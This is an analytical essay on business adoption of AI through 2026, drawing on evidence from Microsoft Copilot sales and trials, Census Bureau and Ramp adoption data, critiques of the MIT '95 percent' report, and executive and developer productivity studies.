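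Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot seats in October, as Millward (2026) notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Growth may have slowed, since another quarter like the spring would have taken Copilot past 40 million seats, and companies usually announce such milestones. Microsoft reported that E7 had reached millions of seats and that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had risen over eightfold in a year.

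Some of the largest buyers have unusual reasons to buy. Accenture has over 740,000 seats, EY has given E7 to 400,000 employees, and KPMG is extending Copilot across a workforce of 276,000. Together these would make up almost 5% of the 30 million seats. All three firms earn fees for helping clients adopt new software, and they can recommend Copilot more credibly if their own staff use it. Orders from the bank HSBC, for 200,000 seats, and from Volkswagen, which plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, are better evidence of ordinary demand.

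At $18 to $24 a month, 30 million seats bring in roughly $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion a year. In April, Microsoft (2026) put the annualized revenue of its whole AI business at $37 billion. At the same prices, the 20 million seats Copilot had then would have supplied only 12% to 16% of that. Selling a seat to every remaining office user, even at $18 a month, would add more than $90 billion a year.

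### A weak product in 2025

The low share at the end of 2025 partly reflected customers' opinion of Copilot itself rather than of AI in general. That summer, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to a report in The Information summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models to improve the product, although Microsoft could already use OpenAI's.

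By April 2026, Agent Mode, which carries out multi-step edits inside a document, had become the standard way to use Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that Agent Mode in Excel "kind of didn't work until it started working", and credited a better model. Microsoft's measure of user satisfaction doubled over the three quarters to June, while seat sales accelerated. The discounts and the new bundle probably helped sales too, but the timing suggests that many employers had been waiting for a product that worked.

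### The missed sales targets

The Information also reported in December 2025 that Microsoft had lowered sales growth targets for some AI products after many salespeople missed them. The report was mainly about Foundry rather than Copilot. Companies use Foundry to build their own AI applications and agents. In one American sales unit, fewer than a fifth of salespeople met a target of 50% growth in Foundry sales in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. Microsoft then cut the target to about 25%, according to the report.

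Microsoft denied the story's main point. A spokesperson said the story confused growth targets with sales quotas, and that Microsoft had not lowered its total quotas for AI products. Both accounts could be true, because a company can lower one team's growth target for one product while raising the total quota across all teams.

Any weakness in 2025 was short-lived. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that Foundry's revenue had more than doubled in a year, and in October that it had more than tripled. Both growth rates are far above even the original 50% target. The missed targets are decent evidence that businesses were slow to start building with AI in 2024 and early 2025, but we can infer little from them about demand a year later.

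### Whether employees use it

A company can buy seats that its employees don't use, so Microsoft also publishes usage figures. In July 2026 it said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement matched that of Outlook and Teams. It also said that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of installing Copilot, a level that had once taken months to reach. But Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and someone who opens Copilot once a month could count as active.

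Daily users rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, according to the transcript of Microsoft's October call (*Microsoft Corporation*, 2026). If that figure counts only people with paid seats, use was probably growing faster than sales, because seats would have had to increase by about 15 million to grow at the same rate. But Nadella didn't say whom the figure covered, and Microsoft was then combining its consumer and business Copilot apps into one (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*).

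Renewals would be more informative, since an employer that renews has seen what Copilot does for its staff. Microsoft hasn't given a renewal rate on its 2026 earnings calls. Its seat additions are net of cancellations, so customers can't have cancelled many seats compared with the number they added. But Microsoft 365 contracts often run for three years, and Microsoft sold at least half of the 30 million seats in 2026, so many of those buyers won't have to decide whether to renew until 2029.

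### What trials found

In the largest early government trial, 20,000 British civil servants used Copilot for the last three months of 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at 1,000 licenses over the same months. Most users were satisfied, but the average user took little more than one Copilot action per working day. When evaluators watched staff do set tasks, those with Copilot wrote summaries faster than colleagues without it, but their Excel analysis was slower and worse. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

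The best-designed study is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by three Microsoft researchers and a Harvard economist. The experiment covered 7,137 employees at 66 companies and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to Copilot for six months. The researchers measured behavior from software usage records instead of asking people. In the second half of the experiment, employees who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work they did.

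Two hours a week is close to the 26 minutes a day that the civil servants reported, so their estimate may have been about right. Savings of that size would seem to make Copilot a bargain. If an employee costs $40 an hour, a $24 monthly seat pays for itself once it saves 36 minutes a month. Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to about nine hours a month, worth $360.

The employer, however, doesn't receive the $360. An employee with two free hours a week still draws the same salary, so the company gains only if those hours go into work that brings in money, or if it eventually needs fewer people. That would explain how employees could like Copilot while their finance departments hesitated to buy it for everyone.

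These trials tested Copilot before it had Agent Mode, so they probably understate what the 2026 product can do. In July 2026, Nadella cited a newer trial at England's National Health Service, in which Copilot saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. He didn't explain how the trial measured this, but the health service was impressed enough to begin giving Copilot to 505,000 people.

### Slow seat sales during a shortage of chips

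Azure was short of capacity throughout this period. It may seem odd that one company could have too few buyers for its AI and too few chips to run it, but this can happen when it sells seats at a fixed price. Here is an example with invented monthly figures, in which usage billing charges twice the cost of the compute:

| Employee | Cost of compute | Revenue from a seat | Left over from the seat | Revenue from usage billing | Left over from usage billing |
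|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $4 | $24 | $20 | $8 | $4 |
| Heavy user | $40 | $24 | –$16 | $80 | $40 |

When Microsoft sells Copilot by the seat, it profits most from people who rarely use it. If a light user becomes a heavy one, Microsoft needs ten times the compute to serve them but collects no more revenue. Under usage billing, the same change would bring in another $72. Heavier use of existing seats can therefore worsen a chip shortage without adding to revenue.

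Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July that rising Copilot use had slightly reduced the gross margin of the division that sells it.

A lack of chips doesn't explain the slow sales, because Microsoft gave Copilot priority for them. In January 2026, Hood told Microsoft's investors that new chips went first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research, and then to Azure's customers. The shortage therefore fell mostly on Azure. Scarce compute could still have hurt Copilot by making it slower, but Microsoft was getting far more from each chip. It said the amount of Copilot work its systems could handle had quadrupled between January and July.

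Microsoft loses some Azure sales today by giving scarce chips to Copilot, a product with fixed revenue. Nadella defended the choice by pointing to what a Copilot customer is worth over many years. A company that finds Copilot slow or unhelpful may not renew and may buy its AI elsewhere.

In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft faced different limits on revenue in two of its businesses. It bills Foundry by use, and Hood said Foundry's revenue beat expectations partly because engineers had freed up chips for its customers. We would expect that if compute was limiting Foundry's sales. In the office business, she blamed a shortfall on "weaker sales execution" in the E3 office plan and in products sold on their own, a problem that more chips wouldn't have fixed.

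### Adding a meter to the seat

In 2026, Microsoft began charging for usage on top of seats. In April, Nadella said that every product Microsoft sold per user would become "a per-user and usage business". Microsoft made the change because agents can use far more compute than a fixed price covers.

GitHub Copilot changed its billing first, on June 1, a few weeks after GitHub stopped taking new subscribers to one of its plans because of the cost. Nadella said Copilot's revenue that quarter rose more than 60% from the previous quarter, although the new billing applied for only one of the three months. Hood said its margins also improved. By October, customers' use of credits, the units in which Microsoft bills for AI work, had more than doubled.

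Microsoft then released Cowork, an agent for office workers that works with a company's own data, in June and began billing for its use in July. The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the following quarter, from a base in the thousands.

Seats and usage also come out of different budgets. Nadella said that IT departments typically pay for seats as standard equipment, while the department that wants a job done pays for the agent that does it. Agents could therefore bring in money from outside IT budgets. But usage billing can make customers reluctant to commit to seats. Renewals of Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service, weakened in early 2026 as customers weighed how much to spend on seats and how much on usage.

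Microsoft made usage billing the default for small and medium-sized businesses on December 1, 2026. Millward reports that the standard limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, which a customer can lower to zero. At Microsoft's 2025 pay-as-you-go price of one cent per credit, the limit is $40 per user per month, more than the list price of the seat.

Few office workers are likely to spend that much soon. Even on Anthropic's plan for large organizations, people who didn't use its coding agent spent less than $75 a month on average, and those customers had chosen a specialist AI lab. If the users of a tenth of Copilot's 30 million seats each used $40 of credits a month, Microsoft would earn about $1.4 billion a year, roughly a fifth of its revenue from the seats themselves. Hood expects office customers to take up usage billing more slowly than programmers did.

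Much of what Microsoft hopes to charge for is also very new. In November, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) introduced tools including Code and Autopilot, an agent that works in the background. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) found that customers needed a place in an early-access program, an extra license or both to use these tools, and that only 76 of the 215 features Microsoft presented at the event were generally available.

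## How many firms use AI, by the US Census Bureau's survey and Ramp's payment data

Copilot's seat count doesn't measure how many firms use AI of any kind. Two regular measurements of this differ widely. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25% of American firms used AI, according to the US Census Bureau. In October, 57% of the businesses that make payments through Ramp, the corporate card provider, paid for AI. Both figures are adoption rates, the share of firms that use or pay for AI, however little. An AI lab's revenue also depends on how much each of those firms spends.

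### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023. Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel gets the questions every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The sample covers nonfarm businesses of all sizes that have employees.

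About 10% of these businesses replied in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That was 117,000 businesses, enough to make the random error in the national rate of AI use small. The rate could still be wrong if firms that use AI are more or less likely than others to reply.

The Census Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see themselves as producers. Others answered no and then told the Bureau's interviewers that they used AI for hiring or accounting, according to a Bureau document quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions".

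The table's rates for September 2023 and late 2025 come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the rate for early 2025 comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The later rates come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks each release of the survey.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
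| Early 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Two weeks to November 16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to May 17, 2026 | AI in any business function | 20.6% |
| Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to October 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
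| Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The jump from 10% to 17.3% came almost entirely from the new wording. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so the jump includes some real growth, but at the earlier pace of about a quarter of a percentage point a month, that would be less than one point. Figures from before and after November 2025 therefore aren't directly comparable. Under the new question, adoption rose by 7.3 points in less than 11 months, more than it rose in two years under the old one.

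In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again because an executive order had renamed AI. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national rate of AI use hardly changed, but more firms answered "do not know", according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

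### Large firms and small ones

Willison averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, which make up one full round of the panels, and found that large firms used AI most:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees. Perhaps this is because some of the smallest are consultants or programmers working almost alone, but the survey results don't include a reason.

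A two-point dip over a few surveys in one size group is weak evidence about demand. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The drop looked like large companies giving up on AI, but under the broader question their rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

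### How Ramp measures adoption

Ramp measures AI adoption from its customers' payments rather than from survey answers. When a customer pays a supplier by card or through Ramp's bill payment service, the customer uploads a receipt or an invoice. Ramp uses software to read the supplier's name and the items listed, and to identify AI subscriptions, tokens and other AI services. A business counts as an adopter for the month if it paid any amount for one of them. Ramp then divides the number of adopters by the number of businesses in its sample, now more than 85,000.

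Ramp's data counts one employee's $20 subscription the same as a million-dollar contract. Ramp can't see free tools, employees' personal accounts or payments customers make through another bank. It probably undercounts users of Google's Gemini, which many firms get as part of their office software. It may also miss some firms that buy Claude through a cloud company, whose invoices may not name the model.

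| Month | Paid for any AI | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| April 2026 | – | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), which reports that April was the first month in which more businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic than OpenAI. The October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Between April and October, Ramp changed how it identifies payments to each supplier (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), so part of OpenAI's apparent recovery may be due to the new method.

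At least half of the firms that pay for AI now pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares of businesses paying each lab add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. These firms can move work from one lab to the other without signing up with a new supplier.

Anthropic also won most of its new customers from firms that already paid for AI. Its share rose by 28 points between December and October, while the share of firms paying for any AI rose by 10. Even if every new adopter chose Anthropic, the other 18 points must have come from existing buyers of AI, unless the change in method explains them.

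### Why one rate is more than twice the other

The Census Bureau counts free use of AI and Ramp doesn't, which makes Ramp's higher rate harder to explain. If the two covered the same firms and both measured perfectly, the Census rate would be higher. Ramp counts payments over a month, while the Bureau asks about two weeks, and this slightly raises Ramp's rate. The effect is small because a firm that pays for AI every month will usually have used it in the past two weeks.

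The typical Ramp customer is larger than most American businesses, and Ramp acknowledges that its customers grow faster and adopt new technology more readily than average. But software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, and the rest include dentists, builders and churches.

If Ramp's rate were high only because it has more customers in industries that use AI heavily, the two measures would agree within each industry. They don't:

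| Industry | Census Bureau, spring 2026 | Ramp, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 73.7% |
| Health care | 21.9% | 42.5% |
| Retail | about 14% | 49.9% |
| All industries | 19.8% | 55.9% |

Most of the Census column comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the health care rate comes from Kent Applied. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the national Census rate rose by about four points between spring and September. Even so, Ramp's rate is roughly double the Census rate in the first three industries and more than triple in retail, so the retailers that use Ramp, a financial startup, to pay their bills are evidently not typical.

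Firm size doesn't explain the gap either. Half of the small businesses on Ramp pay for AI, which is more than the Census rate for firms with at least 250 employees.

The Census Bureau's survey still misses some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 23% said their workers used it for work tasks. So in at least 5% of firms, employees were using AI in a way that the firm didn't count as its own use. The person who fills in the survey may also not know about all of their colleagues' AI use.

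The share of all American firms that now *pay* for AI is probably much closer to the Bureau's 25% than to Ramp's 57%. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, predicts that other businesses will eventually do what Ramp's customers do now, which may turn out to be true.

### Counting employees instead of firms

Some surveys get much higher rates by giving large employers more weight. Suppose nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI, and one firm with 910 employees does. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that does. Weighting by employment raised the Census rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%.

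Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment, according to the news site TechInformed. It uses these figures to reconcile the 18% rate with an employment-weighted estimate of 78%, but firm size can't explain all of the difference. Even if every one of those large firms used AI, and smaller firms used it at the Census rates for October 2026, the weighted rate would be only about 68%. The rest of the difference must come from how the surveys choose respondents and word their questions.

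The same problem is worse in McKinsey's 2026 survey. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organization, but Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey had only 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, and that 36% of them worked at organizations with more than $1 billion of revenue. The result describes large companies, so it can't be compared with a count of all firms.

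An employment-weighted adoption rate is more informative about revenue than a plain count of firms, because a firm with 10,000 employees can buy many more seats than a firm with five. But the weighted rate includes every employee of an adopting firm, even if only the marketing department uses AI. Among firms that reported using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

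### Europe's official figures

Adoption in the European Union looks similar. About 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat asks firms whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose.

In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American production rate of 7% in early 2025 and estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover any purpose, the rate was 17%, half their estimate. The economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question doesn't bring to mind. That is plausible, but European firms may also use AI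 differently from American ones, in which case the European ratio was a poor basis for the estimate.

### Adoption and spending intensity

Total business spending on AI is the number of firms, times the adoption rate, times the average amount that an adopting firm spends. The last of these is spending intensity. It can rise enormously while the adoption rate stays almost still, as in this invented example of 1,000 firms:

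| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms paying for AI | 500 (50%) | 510 (51%) |
| Light users | 490 firms at $1,000 a month | 500 firms at $1,000 a month |
| Heavy users | 10 firms at $100,000 a month | 10 firms at $400,000 a month |
| Total monthly spending | $1.49 million | $4.50 million |

Spending triples, although the adoption rate rises by only one percentage point. The ten new customers add $10,000 a month, while the ten heavy users add $3 million. The median bill doesn't change, so someone watching only that and the adoption rate would conclude that the market had stalled.

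Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. In October 2026 the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200, or about 625 times as much.

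OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew about 4.5-fold, from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion at the end of October 2026, if OpenAI's stayed flat in October. Over roughly the same period, the adoption rate grew 1.2-fold in Ramp's data and 1.4-fold in the Census survey. By either measure, revenue per adopting firm must have more than tripled.

This calculation is rough because the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers, while both adoption rates cover only US firms. Leaving out consumer revenue would probably strengthen the result, since OpenAI's consumer revenue grew more slowly than its business revenue. The result also fits Anthropic's 900% retention rate.

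New customers accounted for more of Anthropic's revenue growth than of the industry's. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic grew 2.7-fold between December 2025 and October 2026, while its annualized revenue grew ninefold. Revenue per customer therefore rose a little more than threefold, contributing more to growth than the increase in customers did.

Spending grew at the median firm as well as in the top 1%. The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* gives Ramp's figures from a few months earlier, when the median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month. By October the median had risen 43% and the top 1%'s figure had risen 36%. For a firm with 100 employees, that meant about $500 more a month at the median and $270,000 more in the top 1%.

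Engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, a smaller share than in the summer. But in the Census survey, the most common use was sales and marketing, reported by 52% of firms that used AI. Many firms use AI to write advertisements, which takes few tokens, while a smaller number have agents writing software all day.

Customer service, the first large exception, grew from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms were using chatbots to serve customers. Kharazian doubts that customer service spending will help OpenAI and Anthropic as much as programming did, because a chatbot that answers routine questions can run on a cheaper model.

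Lower prices also let firms' use of AI grow faster than their spending on it. Among businesses that track their tokens with Ramp, use rose 37% between the last full week of September and the week ending October 23, but spending rose only 9%.

### Why other firms don't use AI

The most common reason firms give for not using AI is that it doesn't apply to their business. When the Census Bureau first asked, in the winter of 2023–24, 80.9% of the firms that neither used AI nor planned to use it gave this reason, according to the research database Empirical Economics of AI. Firms could choose more than one reason.

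The Bureau asked again two years later. Among North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63% said AI wasn't applicable, the NC Department of Commerce reports. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, the same share cited privacy or security, and only 7% cited cost. The earlier figure of 81% was national, so the drop to 63% doesn't establish a trend.

Surveys in other countries also show that cost is a minor obstacle. In the third quarter of 2025, 4.7% of Canadian businesses gave cost as a reason for not planning to use AI, down from 6.1% a year earlier, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025). The British government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the obstacles firms cited most often were a lack of identified need and a lack of skills.

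These answers are evidence that few new customers are waiting for chips. More data centers won't lead a firm to buy AI if it sees no use for it, and a lower price probably won't persuade a firm that doesn't mention cost. The unmet demand that Google and Anthropic described in the spring of 2026 must have come mainly from firms that already used AI and wanted more.

In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to be using it within six months, so only about 4% of firms expected to start. Firms' recent predictions have been accurate. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

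However, "not applicable" may be a poor guide to what firms will want in a few years. Adoption has risen by more than seven percentage points since November 2025, so many firms that had no use for AI then have found one. The answer can also mean that nobody at the firm has looked into it. Eurostat asks only firms that considered AI and decided against it, and they seem to doubt their ability to use it more than they doubt its value. About 70% of them cited a lack of expertise in both 2024 and 2025, while only about 21% in 2024 thought AI wasn't useful to them, according to figures published by the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, BCCI.

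Signing up the firms that don't yet pay for AI would increase the labs' revenue by a smaller percentage than their number of customers. On Ramp, the 1% of businesses that spend the most provide 80% of the two labs' revenue, and the other 56% that pay for AI provide the remaining 20%. If the 43% that don't pay signed up and spent as much as the average firm in that 56%, revenue would rise by about 15%. It would rise by about the same amount if the top 1% spent a fifth more.

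## The MIT "95 percent" report and later studies of what firms gain

A business will keep paying for AI only if it gains more than the AI costs. In 2025 the most quoted evidence on this was the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project on AI agents that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report drove the shares of many technology companies sharply lower that August, according to *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025). The report is weak, but better studies also found small gains at the typical firm, at least through 2025.

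### What the 95% counts

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They estimated how far organizations had got with two kinds of AI. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Kind of AI | Investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it | Successes as a share of pilots |
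|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% covers every organization outside the 5% in the bottom row. Most of them had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they can't be counted as failed pilots. Of all the organizations that ran a pilot, about a quarter succeeded.

The report defines success in more than one way. Beside the chart with these figures, success means that users or executives had noticed "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". The summary says only that 5% of organizations got such tools into production. The appendix requires a measurable result, with returns measured six months after the pilot. A tool could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another.

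The summary also says that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return", although 40% had successfully implemented chatbots. Challapally and colleagues excluded chatbots because these tools mainly make individuals more productive and don't raise profits. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, finds this odd, since a company whose staff get more done should be able to sell more or hire fewer people. But the Copilot trials give the distinction some support, because employees saved time without any detectable change in the amount of work they did.

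### Criticisms and MIT's reply

Wiblin argues that the bar for success was extremely high, because a project that broke even, or that would become profitable the next year, counted as a failure. This is partly right. The report warns that six months may be too short and that it may therefore understate success. But the bar was also vague, because a project that broke even could still pass by raising productivity markedly, and the report relied on the word of users and executives without checking any accounts.

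BigDATAwire complains that the report hardly explains how the 95% was calculated. If it came from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, then the other 5% is two or three organizations. With three successes out of 52, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 16%. That interval assumes a random sample, which this wasn't.

The critics' corrected figure is even less certain. Only about ten of the 52 organizations, a fifth, had pilots, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. That range is too wide to justify replacing "95% of pilots fail" with "a quarter of pilots succeed" as a fact about business.

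The report has other signs of haste. It puts the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing at 50% in one place and about 70% in another, and both figures come from asking executives to divide an imaginary $100. The press overstated the sample size, with Fortune (2025) describing 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

The authors also stood to gain from their conclusion. They blame failed pilots on tools that don't learn or remember, and they recommend AI agents that do, naming NANDA's own technology. Wiblin points out that all four were developing or selling AI agents at the time.

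MIT has since distanced itself from the report. In December 2025 its head of media relations, Kimberly Allen, said MIT investigators had taken part in the report but called it "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". The two authors based at MIT didn't answer written questions about their methods.

The MIT report still offers modest evidence that few organizations had gone beyond chatbots by mid-2025. It also describes a few companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms that had handled customer service and documents.

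A larger survey from the same summer found more widespread gains. The business school Wharton (2025) and the consultancy GBK Collective surveyed about 800 senior US decision makers in June and July 2025. Three out of four reported positive returns on their AI investments, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These leaders were partly judging their own decisions, and a "positive" return could be very small. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with zero returns at 95% of organizations.

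### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked the same questions of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks run three of the four surveys, which makes executives more willing to answer. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them, which helps keep out the impostors common in paid online surveys.

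Each executive chose one of five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, to describe AI's effect on sales per employee over the past three years, with 5% as the line between small and large. The researchers turned the answers into numbers by counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
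| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Average effect on employment | about zero | –0.7% |

American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%. Executives at Britain's information and communications firms reported one of the largest gains so far, only 0.8%.

The 89% shares a problem with NANDA's 95%, because it includes the firms, about 31% of the total, that didn't use AI at all and could hardly have gained from it. If only users noticed an effect, about one in six of them did.

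The main weakness is that executives had to estimate what their sales per employee would have been without AI. Few can do that to within a percentage point, and someone whose firm had gained 0.5% could reasonably answer "no impact". The average also depends on how the answers were converted into numbers. If a typical "small" gain was really 1%, the average would be less than half as large.

Yotzov and colleagues found that their panels' year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment were accurate. That is a reason to take the executives seriously about their own businesses, but they are more used to forecasting next year's sales than what AI will do by 2028.

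Another survey from the same months found more enthusiasm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned 734 American executives, mostly through a regular survey of chief financial officers. On average, the executives reported gains in labor productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services. But they perceived larger gains than the researchers measured. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because the extra revenue arrives late. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, and a trial with programmers gives some reason to think so.

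### Coding tools and coding agents

Programming matters most for the labs' revenue, and it has been studied in the best experiments. In three field trials by Cui and colleagues, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, access to an AI coding assistant was assigned at random among nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks. However, the assistant only suggested the next lines of code, and completing more tasks doesn't necessarily lead to better products or more sales.

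METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, took 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the developers knew their projects unusually well, but their misjudgment is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's own estimates.

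METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools, including coding agents, and published the results in February 2026. Returning developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helps most.

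The developers' refusal is evidence about demand, because it meant giving up paid work. It is weaker evidence of what an employer would pay, because the developers didn't have to pay for an agent out of the value of what it produced. A company that buys a coding agent gains only if faster programming leads to more sales or lower costs, and a trial of single tasks can't measure that.

### Company and workplace records

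Official records don't rely on people's guesses, but they arrive late. Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and jobs. According to Yotzov and colleagues' summary of the study, AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. This doesn't rule out a gain to employers, because a firm's profits can rise while pay and headcount stay flat.

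Studies of large, publicly traded American companies are more favorable. Babina and colleagues found that companies investing more in AI created more new products and were worth more, but successful companies can also afford more AI. Among the British firms in Yotzov and colleagues' data, those whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but either could have caused the other.

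### The productivity J-curve

Many economists expect a delay between buying a technology and gaining from it. A firm that adopts AI has to train people, clean up its data and change who does what, which takes staff away from work that brings in money. Productivity therefore dips before it rises, in a J shape on a graph.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each bring in $200,000 a year. Once the firm has reorganized, AI will make each of them 8% more productive.

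| Year | Employees busy reorganizing | Gain for the others | Sales | Change from before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | – | $20.0 million | – |
| 1 | 6 | 0% | $18.8 million | –6.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | $20.0 million | –0.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 8% | $21.4 million | +6.9% |

In the second year, this firm's executive could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made no difference, even though the investment was about to pay off. A study that ended after six months would count the investment as a failure.

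Part of the dip may only reflect how firms keep their accounts, which don't usually count a redesigned process as output even though it has lasting value. Another part is real, because work slows down and things go wrong while staff make the change.

### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in manufacturing. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and matched the answers to official data on output and jobs. The 2021 survey was mandatory and covered about 28,500 factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of them used any AI.

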